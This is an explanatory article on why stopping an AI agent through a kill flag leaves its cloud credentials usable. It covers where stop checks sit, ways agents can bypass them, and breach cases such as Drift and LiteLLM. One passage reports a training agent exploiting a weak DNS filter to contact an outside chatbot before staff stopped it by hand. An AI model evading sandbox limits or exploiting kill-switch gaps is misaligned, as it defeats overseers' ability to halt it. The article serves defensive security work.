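# Soft revocation of AI agent credentials: stopping an agent while its cloud access keys still work

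## Agents, cloud identities and two ways of revoking them

Soft revocation stops an AI agent through a setting that its own software checks, but leaves valid the account and keys it uses to reach cloud services. Any person or program with a copy of those keys can still use them. True revocation ends the access itself, so that no service accepts any credential the agent held or obtained. An operator in a hurry can easily mistake soft revocation for true revocation, because the agent stops getting things done in both cases.

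An agent here is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools and services. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets digital identity standards, defines agents in nearly the same way. Its definition excludes chatbots that only produce text but includes chat programs that can call external tools.

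### How an agent reaches a cloud service

The model reaches the cloud only through the agent runtime, a program that runs the model in a loop. The runtime gives the model a list of available tools, and the model returns a structured request, such as to pay an invoice. The runtime executes the request, feeds the result back to the model and waits for the next request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats the model's choice of a tool as only a proposal, and another part of the system still has to decide whether to allow the action.

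To execute anything in a cloud, the runtime needs an identity there. This is an account that the runtime uses to make requests, and an administrator attaches permissions to it. The runtime must also prove that it acts for that identity. The simplest proof is an access key, a long-lived secret that works until someone disables or deletes it. Such static keys are weak because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, anyone who has the key can use it. The cloud service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised runtime that sends the same key.

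A temporary credential limits the damage by expiring. An issuer, the service that hands out such credentials, grants each one for a fixed time based on a key, a role or a login. On the cloud platform Amazon Web Services (AWS), they last from a few minutes to several hours, according to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, and AWS refuses them once they expire. The holder can request a new one before the old one expires, if still permitted to do so. AWS lists as an advantage that nobody has to revoke these credentials explicitly when they are no longer needed. Expiry is enough for a forgotten credential, but it helps little when an operator wants to revoke one immediately and it still has hours left.

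AWS checks who is making a request (authentication) and whether that identity is allowed to do what it requests (authorization). It decides authorization using policies, which are documents that administrators attach to identities or resources. AWS therefore refuses a request made with a valid key if the identity behind the key lacks permission.

A system's enforcement point is where it allows or refuses a request. The decision may be made elsewhere, as in an established pattern South describes, where a gateway intercepts each request and a separate service returns "permit" or "deny". Someone trying to cut off an agent can act on either of the two checks, authentication or authorization. Disabling a key makes authentication fail, because the secret no longer proves anything. A deny policy is a rule in the cloud's permission system that refuses requests at the authorization check, even when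 the credential is valid. A setting in the agent's own configuration affects neither check unless someone has connected it to them.

### The invoice agent

Suppose a company runs an agent that reads incoming invoices and pays them. Its runtime holds an access key. At 09:00 the runtime uses the key to obtain a 12-hour session, a temporary credential that expires at 21:00. Over the next hour the agent queues a batch of payments for another program to carry out. At 10:00 an operator notices something odd and sets `enabled: false` in the agent's configuration. The runtime reads the value and stops.

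According to AWS's *GetSessionToken*, 12 hours is the default length of a session that an AWS user account requests with its long-term credentials, and the caller can request any length from 15 minutes to 36 hours.

The operator's action at 10:00 was a soft revocation. The value `enabled: false` is a kill flag, a stored value that software checks before letting an agent act. How much it stops depends on where the software makes that check. The cloud account is unchanged. The session has eleven hours left, and the access key has no expiry date.

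True revocation means that no service accepts any of the agent's credentials, original or derived. For the invoice agent, services must reject both the key and the session that the runtime obtained with it. The definition does not cover queued payments, because the agent has already handed over those instructions and the program that executes them may use its own credentials.

True revocation does not switch the agent off, either. If the operator had revoked the key and the session without setting the kill flag, the runtime could have kept requesting steps from the model and using anything that needs no cloud credential, such as files on its own machine, although every call to the cloud would have failed. An operator facing a misbehaving agent will therefore usually want to set the kill flag as well as revoke the credentials.

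De-provisioning goes further than either, permanently removing an identity along with its permissions and registrations. The company then has no invoice-agent account to re-enable, so bringing the agent back requires creating a new identity and granting it permissions again.

"Soft revocation" also has other meanings. In OpenPGP, a standard for encrypting and signing messages, it means retiring or replacing a key that nobody has compromised, so recipients can still accept signatures made before the revocation (Gillmor and Gallagher, 2025, *Revocation in OpenPGP*). In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, a paper on agent memory, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) use the term for a contradicted fact that a memory system marks as invalid but does not delete.

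### Revoked but still registered

South's white paper separates revocation from de-provisioning, and uses "revocation" more narrowly than "true revocation" above. In the paper, revocation immediately ends an agent's active session, while de-provisioning removes the agent's identity and all its entitlements. Revoking a compromised identity without de-provisioning it is a security problem, because the identity may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other services, "representing a dormant but persistent threat".

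In the invoice case, if the operator only ends the 09:00 session, the account remains, the access key can obtain another session, and any outside service that lists the account as a trusted user still lists it.

For companies, South therefore wants the departure of an agent to follow a fixed procedure, much like that of an employee:

1. The central identity provider, the system that holds the company's accounts, deletes the agent's identity, which also invalidates the associated credentials. The white paper's preferred instrument is a delete operation in SCIM, a protocol for creating, changing and removing accounts across many applications.
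2. The identity provider notifies every other domain that relied on the identity.
3. Those services strike the agent's identifier from their access lists, so that no orphaned privileges remain.
4. Someone transfers or shuts down the resources that the agent owned.

When the paper appeared, the SCIM extension that would treat an agent as its own type of account was still an experimental draft.

A kill flag leaves much more access in place than the situation described as a concern in the white paper. South's dormant identity has at least lost its current session. At 10:01 the invoice agent is dormant, but its identity is still fully active and has lost no access.

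Surapani and colleagues address the same gap through record-keeping. They propose that an agent's identity should always be in one of four states: registered, active, suspended or retired. The states are meant to keep people from confusing revocation with deletion, and to preserve the audit records needed to prove later which agent did what. They also think that revoking an agent is harder than off-boarding a person, and they list many reasons to do it. Some are security problems, such as leaked credentials, abnormal call patterns and detected prompt injections (text planted in a document or message to hijack the model). Others are ordinary events, such as the end of a task, the removal of a tool or a change of model. An organization that follows the list will routinely revoke agents, most of which will have done nothing wrong.

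A state recorded in a register restricts an agent only if an enforcement point acts on it. The company's inventory could show the invoice agent as "suspended" from 10:00 while AWS accepts its key all day. The four-state model provides useful vocabulary and gives an auditor something to compare with the cloud's own settings, but someone still has to make that comparison.

South wants the identity permanently removed so that no authority survives, while Surapani and colleagues want a retired identity to leave evidence. These aims conflict less than they seem to, because a company can keep logs about an account that it has deleted. Whether to delete or only disable the account is a practical choice that belongs with the steps of carrying out a revocation.

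### Removing a permission or overriding it

Computer scientists developed much of this vocabulary long before language models had access keys. *Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) classifies the ways a system can take back a permission, building on schemes already implemented in database systems. It considers systems in which a resource's owner can grant others both access and the right to pass that access on, so that chains of permissions form.

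The classification has three dimensions with two options each, giving eight kinds of revocation. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) restates them as follows.

| Dimension | What it settles | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Whether the revocation reaches those to whom the recipient passed the permission on | Local: it affects only the direct recipient. Global: it affects everyone whom the recipient in turn authorized. |
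| Dominance | What happens to permissions that the recipient holds from other grantors | Weak: they stay. Strong: they go too, where those grantors depend on the revoker. |
| Resilience | Whether the system removes the permission or overrides it | Delete: it removes the positive authorization. Negative: it adds a negative authorization, which inactivates the positive one. |

To see how revocation propagates, suppose the finance director owns the payment account and has granted the invoice agent the right to pay and to delegate. The invoice agent has then granted the right to pay to a sub-agent that handles foreign invoices. A weak global delete removes the director's grant, then every grant made by anyone who loses the right to delegate as a result, so both agents lose access. A weak local delete also removes both grants, but then reissues the sub-agent's permission directly from the director,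 so the sub-agent can keep paying foreign invoices.

The choice between these depends on the reason for the revocation. Cramer and colleagues write that when an employee moves to another post, the permissions they granted to coworkers should stand, but when a user has abused their rights, the permissions they granted should be revoked too. Similarly, an agent's grants should stand if the company is replacing it on schedule, but should be revoked if an attacker may have taken it over.

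Dominance matters when an agent has the same permission from more than one source. For example, the director and the treasurer, whose own authority comes from the director, may each have given the invoice agent the right to pay. A weak revocation by the director leaves the treasurer's grant in force, while a strong revocation removes it too.

Resilience is the dimension most relevant here. Deleting a permission does not keep it revoked, because another grantor can grant the same permission again an hour later. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, describe a negative authorization as overruling both existing and new grants until someone withdraws it. It is also easy to reverse, because the original grants remain on file. In the simplest case, the weak global negative, reversing it means deleting one record.

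The effect of a negative authorization depends on how the system resolves conflicts between permissions and denials. In the 2014 paper, a negative authorization from one grantor cancels only that grantor's permission and leaves permissions from others active. In AWS, by contrast, an explicit deny in any policy overrides any allow in any policy. A deny policy is therefore a good way to stop an agent in an emergency, because the operator does not need to find every grant the agent ever received.

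Cramer and colleagues found a flaw in the 2001 definitions. When several negative authorizations interact, a system built on those definitions could still let a user in even though every chain of permission from the owner ran through someone who had issued a negative against that user. The safe definition prevents this, but it makes deciding whether a given user has access NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in a manageable time as the system grows. The problem becomes tractable again if the system limits the length of delegation chains or if the users form a strict tree. In AWS, a single matching explicit deny is enough to block a request.

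The classification covers only permissions, so it does not include disabling an access key. It does not include a kill flag either, although a kill flag resembles a negative authorization in that it leaves every grant on file and a single edit undoes it. All eight schemes change the records that the permission system uses to decide on a request, whereas the kill flag is a line, `enabled: false`, in the invoice agent's configuration, which AWS does not check.

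## How a kill flag stops an agent

A kill flag works only when a program reads it and stops the agent. When the operator of the invoice agent set `enabled: false` at 10:00, the runtime read the value promptly. In another system, the agent might have kept working for a minute or until its next restart.

### One check, step by step

The kill flag can be stored in a configuration file on the agent's machine, in a database, or in a central service that many agents share. A file on one machine stops only the copy running there. If the company runs four copies, the operator has to know about all of them and edit four files. A central store needs only one edit, but every copy must reach it over the network.

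How soon the agent stops also depends on when its runtime reads the flag. A runtime that reads its configuration only at start-up will keep paying invoices until someone restarts it. If the runtime reads the flag before each action, the agent stops before the next one, but any action that has already passed the check still finishes, so the flag can't stop a payment request that has already been sent.

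Checking a central store before every action adds a network round trip, so busy systems often cache the last answer, reusing it for a set period. That period limits how stale the answer can be. With a 60-second cache and a payment every ten seconds, the invoice agent could start about six more payments after the operator sets the flag.

The designer also has to decide what happens when the program cannot read the flag's value. A check that fails open lets the agent carry on, so a network fault, or an attacker who can cause one, disables the flag. A check that fails closed refuses every action until the value is readable again. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe a control system for company agents that fails closed. They acknowledge that an outage in the control system stops every agent it governs, but they still prefer this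 design because a control that fails open gives guarantees only while nothing is wrong.

### Five places for the check

A kill flag can act at several points between an agent starting and affecting a cloud service. The table assumes that the flag works at each point and that nobody has changed the agent's cloud identity.

| Place of the check | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own loop | The next step of that runtime | Tool calls already under way, other programs the runtime has started, and copies of the runtime without the check |
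| The scheduler that starts the agent | New runs | The current run, until it ends by itself |
| The gateway to the model | New model output, and so new decisions | The runtime's process, the tool calls that the model has already requested, and ordinary code that uses the agent's keys |
| The gateway to the tools | Every call that passes through the gateway | The model's output, and any call that the runtime makes directly |
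| The issuer | New temporary credentials | Sessions already issued, until they expire, and direct use of the access key |

A check in the agent's own loop is popular because it takes only a few lines of code. Oswal and Cadeddu consider checks inside the agent's process the most common approach and structurally the weakest. If the agent's program fails, the check fails with it, and the same team modifies both in the same deployment. A runtime that hangs mid-step never reaches the line that reads the flag. Ready-made stop controls can fail too. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that none of their stop controls fully worked.

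A check in the scheduler suits an agent that starts often and finishes quickly. If the invoice agent ran for five minutes every hour, a flag checked there would end its work within five minutes. For an agent that runs all day, the check has almost no effect by itself, but it is still useful alongside another check because many systems automatically restart a program that has died. If an operator kills the process without blocking the restart, the agent may be working again a few seconds later.

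### Control Room and the gateway to the model

OpenAI placed its check between the agent and the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. The company announced it on 9 November 2026. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes the sequence:

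1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation, and the job's code requests a unique ID from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitoring system has asked Control Room to terminate the job, Control Room denies the request and the model generates nothing more for that job.

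The flag therefore applies to a job rather than a model. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains that one job may use several models on several engines, and one engine may serve several jobs. A single entry in Control Room stops the job on every engine it uses, while other jobs on those engines keep running.

The 35-second delay comes from a cache that OpenAI put between the engines and the service because the engines handle so many requests. The delay is short for a human operator, but a fast agent can request and execute several tool calls in that time. OpenAI told the press that it was working to reduce the delay to zero.

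OpenAI chose the inference engine because it did not trust job code with a critical protection. Researchers and teams write that code and change it often, while nearly all research inference runs through a few uniform paths, so a broken experiment can still be stopped. The system also fails closed. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this already applied to research on frontier models at launch, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to the remaining research within days.

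CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process can keep running after Control Room has withdrawn its authorization, though it gets no more output from the model. If a script in that process holds a cloud key, it can still use the key for tasks that don't need the model, such as copying files in a loop. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no count of how often it has used the system, so the 35-second figure is the company's own.

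They also cover only the last part of the time it takes to stop an agent. In September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI exploited a weak filter on domain-name lookups to query an outside chatbot. Diario TI reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, staff were unsure whether it should stop, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. A faster flag would have saved almost no time while people were still deciding whether to use it. Automatic termination would have helped. The new system, Control Room, accepts stop orders directly from the monitor, although OpenAI did not explicitly link it to that incident.

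### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

A few days earlier, on 3 November 2026, the American security company CrowdStrike launched a commercial product that works at much the same point. The product, AI Kill Switch, is part of Falcon Guardian, which monitors the AI agents inside a customer's organization. According to the announcement, an administrator can use it to terminate a running agent, keep that agent from relaunching on a given machine or group of machines, and cut off its access to the company network.

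At launch, CrowdStrike's AI kill switch did less than the word "terminate" suggests. According to the announcement, it stops the agent "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", meaning the laptop or server where the agent runs. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reported that the feature could block access to models through an AI gateway, while controls across endpoints, cloud environments and identities were still in development. CrowdStrike's blog (2026) likewise presents the switch as quick control over model access and a foundation for wider containment.

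A customer who used it on the invoice agent in November 2026 would have cut the agent off from its model but left the AWS account behind the agent unchanged. Cutting the runtime's network connection also stops it from calling AWS, but does not disable a copy of the key on another machine.

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, also raised an objection to the launch that applies to every kill flag. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, he compares the switch to a brake, because the driver still has to know when to press it. He thinks the hard part is identifying which agent to stop in time and proving afterwards what it did. OpenAI's two and a half hours in September support his point about timing.

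### The gateway to the tools and the issuer

Oswal and Cadeddu's design checks a kill switch before the agent acts. Suppose a customer-support agent is about to email a summary to a business partner. It first requests authorization from a central service, presenting a short-lived credential that proves which program is making the request. In the same request, the service checks both the company's policy on that type of action and the state of the kill switch. If an operator has switched the agent off, the service denies the request and the email should not go out.

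The service checks the switch each time it authorizes an action, so the stop takes effect at the agent's next action. The check has to be fast because it delays every request from every agent. Oswal and Cadeddu add that operators hesitate to use a slow kill switch.

The weakness of this design is that the permission or denial goes back to the agent, "which proceeds or does not". A correctly built runtime will stop when denied, but one that has a bug or that an attacker has taken over could ignore the denial if it has another way to reach the mail server. A gateway that makes the call itself avoids this problem, because a refused call never leaves the gateway. Some vendors sell controls at this level. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* mentions one from Straiker that can withdraw an agent's access to particular tools, programming interfaces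 and data.

There is little evidence so far for the Oswal and Cadeddu system. It runs in a small number of private pilots, and its designers, who work for the company that builds it, claim no measured results. They do describe the engineering in detail, including its drawbacks. Each governed agent needs an additional helper program to obtain and renew its credentials, and connecting the first agent takes several times as much code as an ungoverned one. The designers concede that checks in the agent's own process are simpler and good enough when the agent has a small, fixed set of actions, runs inside one organization, and no outsider needs to be convinced.

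Their system also shows how a flag works at the issuer. The agent's credentials expire within minutes, so an operator can revoke them by not issuing new ones. This works only because the credentials are short-lived; the same refusal at 10:00 would not have affected the invoice agent's 12-hour session. Oswal and Cadeddu evidently found even minutes too long for a program that acts in a loop, since they added the kill switch to stop the agent without waiting for a credential to expire.

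### Speed, reversal and preserved state

The kill flag is still useful because an operator can set it with one edit, without first finding out which credentials the agent holds or in how many clouds. True revocation requires that inventory, and the flag stops the agent's own next payment while someone compiles the list.

The flag is also easy to undo. If the odd thing that the operator noticed at 10:00 turns out to be a supplier's new bank account, the operator sets the value back and the agent resumes at 10:20 with the same identity and permissions. If the operator had replaced the key instead, the new key would have to reach every place where the agent uses it. Because a false alarm does so little harm, an operator can reasonably set the flag while the evidence is still unclear. CrowdStrike's switch is also designed to be reversible. *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can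 stop internal agents* (Subin, 2026) reports that the switch leaves the agent's code in place and that a human decides both to cut the agent off and to reinstate it.

Depending on how the runtime stops, a paused agent's memory may still contain its exchange with the model, the invoices it has read and the payments it was about to make. An investigator who wants to know whether a document hijacked the agent will look there first, but killing the process or deleting the machine can destroy this evidence. The memory may also contain the access key, so anyone who saves a copy for an investigation has to protect that copy as carefully as the key.

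### When a flag amounts to revocation

Defenders of kill flags have a serious argument that stopping an agent can amount to revoking its access. Suppose the invoice agent could reach the payment service only through a gateway that holds the key and checks the flag on every call. Once the operator set the flag, the agent could not pay anything. Insisting that its access was still live because the gateway still held a key would seem pedantic.

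The argument rests on three premises:

1. Every route from the agent to the resource passes the check.
2. The agent holds no key that works anywhere else.
3. The value that the check reads is current.

If all three conditions hold, the flag meets the definition of true revocation, because the agent's only remaining credential is the one it presents to the gateway, and the gateway rejects it.

Security engineers call the first premise complete mediation, the principle that a system must check every access to every object. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975. In Khan's version, an external gate that holds back an agent's actions can guarantee a stop only if every path to an effect in the outside world goes through it.

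This is hard to establish because the routes that break it are the ones nobody has listed. CrowdStrike's model gateway monitors an agent's traffic to models elsewhere on the network, but an agent can also run a model on its own machine. In a second press release, CrowdStrike (2026) argued that tools monitoring only the network miss this activity and that one control point is not enough. The company has an interest in selling controls at several points, but the technical claim is sound. OpenAI seems to take the same risk seriously, since it continuously checks for models running outside Control Room. Oswal and Cadeddu raise the wider problem that anyone who can call a programming interface can create an agent, so a control system limited to known agents covers only the compliant ones.

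Whether a kill flag amounts to revocation depends on the resource. Control Room's flag comes close to revoking access to model output, because research jobs get that output from inference engines that check with the service. It does not revoke access to a payment account at all. A runtime that calls AWS directly also bypasses the inference engines, so the same flag can effectively revoke the model but leave the agent's cloud access untouched.

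David Redell's revocable intermediary, an operating systems design from the 1970s, meets the second premise. It gives the recipient access to a go-between instead of the resource itself. The go-between passes requests on until the owner disables it. After that, the recipient's reference no longer reaches the resource, and the owner does not have to find or retrieve copies of the reference. A credential broker, a service that holds the keys and makes calls for the agent, applies this design to cloud access.

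The job ID in Control Room partly has this quality, because it lets a job request model output but is not itself a key to a cloud account. An access key stored on the agent's own disk does not meet the premise at all.

Caching affects the third premise, but a known delay weakens the argument only slightly. Control Room can still claim "revoked within 35 seconds", which an operator can plan around, and the cloud providers' own revocations also take time to apply everywhere. An unknown delay is much worse, because a reader that has lost its connection to the store may keep using an old value for weeks, and nobody will notice as long as the value is supposed to be `enabled: true`.

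Oswal and Cadeddu describe failures of this kind in their own system, though not in the kill switch. A component meant to verify records verified none for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. They had also built a separate readiness check in a way that left it unable to report a fault. In both cases the system treated the absence of reported faults as a sign of health, so a disconnected part looked the same as a working one. An operator who has never set the flag on a running agent has no better evidence that the flag works.

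The first two premises don't hold for the invoice agent. Its runtime calls AWS directly, and it holds a key that works from any machine that can reach AWS. The company could move `enabled: false` to a central store and have the runtime read it before every action, without caching. The agent would then stop sooner, but a thief with a copy of the key could still use it.

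## What a live credential allows after the agent is stopped

An operator stops a company's invoice agent at 10:00 by setting `enabled: false`. Four hours later, AWS receives a request to download the company's stored invoices. The request is signed with the agent's access key but comes from a machine the company has never used. AWS will allow the download if the agent had permission to make it that morning.

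### What AWS checks

An AWS access key has two parts: an identifier, which travels with each request, and a secret, which does not. The sender uses the secret to compute a signature, a string that nobody without the secret could produce for that request. AWS then makes several checks:

1. It looks up the identifier to find the identity behind it. The request fails if someone has disabled or deleted the key.
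2. It computes the signature independently and compares the two. The request also fails if its time stamp is more than a few minutes off, which makes it harder for an eavesdropper to resend an old request.
3. If the request uses a temporary credential, AWS checks the session token that comes with it and whether the session has expired.
4. It evaluates the policies that apply to the identity and the resource to decide whether they allow the action.

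The 14:00 request passes every check because the key is active, the signature is correct, and nobody has changed the policies since the morning. AWS never reads the agent's configuration file, and it does not check whether the runtime is running or whether a language model chose the action.

Many other services rely on OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one application to act in another without giving it their password. The application receives an access token, and often a refresh token that it can exchange for new access tokens. The receiving service checks that the access token is genuine, is still valid, and covers the requested action. Requests made with ordinary OAuth tokens don't need a signature, so anyone who obtains a token can use it.

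### Copies in files, logs and other services

Keys get copied because programs need them to start. A developer pastes the invoice agent's key into a configuration file for a test, and the file ends up in a code repository, which keeps old versions. The runtime crashes and writes its settings, including the key, to a log. A backup then copies the repository and the log. The operator who sets the kill flag at 10:00 may not know about any of these copies.

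Removing a published copy of a key does not disable the key either. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) quotes an account of one such case from LiteLLM, which makes an open-source gateway to language models. On 27 May 2026, someone at the company published a configuration file in a public GitHub repository, exposing the master key to the platform on which the company ran its agents. Staff quickly noticed, overwrote the published version and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

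An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days later. The attacker found a GitHub token on the agent platform, where LiteLLM had put it so its agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to an owner of the company's GitHub organization and nobody had restricted it to that task, so it gave the attacker owner-level access to every repository. The attacker used it to steal two engineers' tokens, and on 21 October published a malicious version of LiteLLM's software that stole credentials from the machines where people installed it.

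LiteLLM made the right decision in May but recorded it only on a list, which had no effect on the master key. Setting `enabled: false` likewise has no effect on the invoice agent's key.

Companies and individuals also deliberately give copies of their credentials to other services. OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, has a console that stored its users' keys to AI providers. According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026), a breach of that console may have exposed keys belonging to 1.4% of users, and OpenCode told users to revoke them. Stopping the coding agent on a user's computer would not have protected a key stored in the console.

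### Shared keys and restarted agents

A live key can be misused without being stolen, because other programs may share it. Creating a separate identity for every program takes work, so a team may let the invoice agent, a nightly reporting script and a second agent all use one key. The kill flag stops only the invoice agent. If someone has tampered with the second agent, it can still use the key to do everything the invoice agent could.

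Sharing the key also makes true revocation harder, because disabling it would break the nightly report. An operator who is unsure what else depends on a key has a reason to leave it active. Sharing also makes the cloud's logs less useful, since AWS records the same identity for all three programs and a stranger's requests can look like those of the reporting script.

The stopped agent may also restart, because many companies have a deployment system that starts new copies from a template after a failure or a new release. If the operator changed `enabled` to `false` only on the running machine, the new copy may start with the template's value, `true`. A developer might also restore an older version of the runtime that does not check the flag. In both cases the template supplies the access key, and the invoice agent resumes paying invoices. If the operator had also disabled the key, the restarted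 agent would have failed at its first call to AWS.

AI agents have also used credentials they came across while working, so a forgotten key in a file is available to any agent that can read the file.

### The Drift tokens

An outsider may have stolen the credential before the operator stopped the agent. The 2025 theft of tokens from Drift shows how much a thief can do without touching the agent. Drift, a chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, answers visitors on companies' websites and identifies possible customers. Many companies had granted Drift OAuth tokens for their accounts at Salesforce, a service that stores customer records.

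The intrusion began months before anyone used those tokens. Salesloft said in a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* that intruders had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025. They later entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruders exported large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. They then searched the data for more credentials, including AWS access keys. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Google later found that the intruders had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of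 Google Workspace accounts.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website, published a detailed timeline of its own case:

| Date in August 2025 | What happened at Cloudflare |
|---|---|
| 12 | The intruder logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with a credential stolen from the Drift integration. |
| 13–16 | The intruder studies how the account stores support cases and counts them. |
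| 17 | The intruder copies the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deletes the export job to hide it. |
| 20 | Salesloft cuts the connections between Drift and Salesforce for all customers. Cloudflare does not yet know that this concerns it. |
| 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare. |
| 25 | Cloudflare disables the Drift user account and revokes its client ID and secrets. |

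The intruder never needed the chat agent to be running. If Cloudflare had removed the chat window from its website on 13 August but left the integration in place, the intruder could still have copied the support cases four days later.

The revocation on 20 August also did not disable other credentials in the stolen data. Customers had sometimes pasted keys into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens, which give programs access to its services, in the stolen text. Until Cloudflare replaced them all, an intruder who had lost the Drift token could still have tried these, though the company saw no sign of misuse. On 9 August, the same intruder had tested another Cloudflare customer's token, but it was invalid.

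SpyCloud (2025), a security company, said in its first statement that it was a former customer of Salesloft and Drift. A token still connected Drift to its Salesforce account, and SpyCloud cut off that access only after it learned of the possible intrusion. It believed that the intruders had reached ordinary customer-relationship records.

The number usually given for the whole campaign is 700 organizations. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations", which is a count of organizations at risk rather than confirmed thefts. Okta, which sells identity software, later wrote that the breach had "exposed 700+ companies" and that the attackers had access across all of them. Cloudflare spoke of hundreds of affected companies.

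### The Context.ai tokens and Vercel

A similar theft in 2026 involved a product that its maker was shutting down. Context.ai had released an "AI Office Suite" in June 2025, whose agents could prepare documents and act in a user's other applications. The company reported in its *Security Update* (2026) that it had found an intruder in its AWS environment that March, and that the intruder had probably taken some users' OAuth tokens.

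One of those users worked at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but the employee had signed up with a work account and granted the suite "Allow All" permissions. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, then the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached some of Vercel's internal systems.

These systems held customers' environment variables, settings that a hosting service passes to a program when it starts. Customers often store keys in them. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody can read it back. The attacker obtained variables without that mark, so one employee's token led to keys belonging to Vercel's customers.

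Context.ai says the intruder took the tokens before the company shut down the AWS environment, so the office suite's servers were still running at the time. The company says it shut the environment down after finding the intruder, "to fully deprecate the consumer product". The word "fully" may mean that Context.ai had already begun to withdraw the suite. PebbleFlow, a software vendor writing about the breach, calls the suite deprecated at the time of the intrusion, but Context.ai's statement does not confirm that.

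It is less clear whether the suite was still running when the attacker used the token against Vercel. Neither company gave a date for this step in its statement. The security vendor Trend Micro estimates that the attacker entered the employee's Google account in March and Vercel's systems in March or April. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) quotes Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security, who noticed that a browser extension linked to the suite had disappeared from Google's store on 27 March. Both companies published their statements on 19 April, and Vercel declared the incident closed on 16 October.

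Shutting down Context.ai's servers could not by itself revoke the tokens, so the order of events matters less. Google decides whether to accept tokens for Google Workspace, so someone had to revoke them with Google. Context.ai does not say when anyone did.

*The Revocation Horizon*, an unsigned essay from Verik Editorial, gives a longer gap of two months between the theft of the credentials and when they stopped working, counting from malware on a Context.ai employee's computer in February. Context.ai says the tokens were stolen in the March incident and doesn't say when they stopped working, so its statement doesn't support that figure. If the essay's February date is right, two months is best read as the length of the wider intrusion.

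Vercel warned its customers that deleting their projects, or even their whole account, would not remove the risk, because the stolen keys might still work elsewhere. Customers had to replace the keys first. The same advice applies to any agent that someone has switched off or deleted.

### Nobody watches a stopped agent

While the invoice agent is running, suppliers complain about late payments, developers read its error messages, and someone in finance notices the cost of the model. These reasons to look at the agent end when it is stopped at 10:00. The runtime writes no new log entries, and a dashboard that shows the agent as "off" gives nobody a reason to open the cloud's own logs.

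The AWS logs matter because a request from another machine never passes through the agent's runtime. At 14:00, the runtime's log is empty, while AWS has a record of someone downloading the invoices. NHIMG's *What breaks when revocation does not propagate across distributed agents?* describes the result as a false sense of containment. NHIMG, which publishes guidance on accounts used by software, adds that many security teams discover leftover agent access only when they review an incident.

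A stopped agent should be easier to monitor than a working one. The invoice agent should make no requests after 10:00, so a single request with its key is enough to raise an alarm. This is harder if other programs share the key.

An investigator may have reason to leave a credential active for a while, to see who uses it. That is reasonable only if someone is watching and the credential can no longer do harm. A deny policy allows both, because AWS refuses the requests but can still log the attempts. An operator who only sets `enabled: false` leaves the credential able to do harm and doesn't learn who uses it.

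Survey figures suggest that few organizations have a routine for revoking credentials, though the evidence is weak and comes largely from interested parties. NHIMG reports that only 20% of organizations have formal processes for offboarding and revoking API keys. It cites its own guide for the number but doesn't identify the survey or its sample size, so the figure is hard to assess. Okta's survey, *AI at Work 2025*, found that 91% of organizations were using AI agents and 10% had a solid strategy for managing non-human identities. Okta sells products for this, and respondents judged for themselves whether their strategy was "solid". A company without a strategy may still disable its old keys. None of these figures measures how many stopped agents still have working credentials.

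### What determines the damage

A credential's remaining lifetime limits how long anyone can use it. LiteLLM's master key had been public in May, and a credential that expired within a day would have been useless to the attacker in October unless it could be renewed.

Some researchers want to go further and make an agent's credential expire when the agent's controller stops. Verik Editorial summarizes a preprint from May 2026 in which Saurabh Deochake proposes "heartbeat-bound" credentials. The controlling program regularly issues a signed proof that it is still active, and services reject the agent's credential if the latest proof is too old. The longest time for which a credential can outlive its controller is

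*maximum validity + heartbeat interval + clock error*

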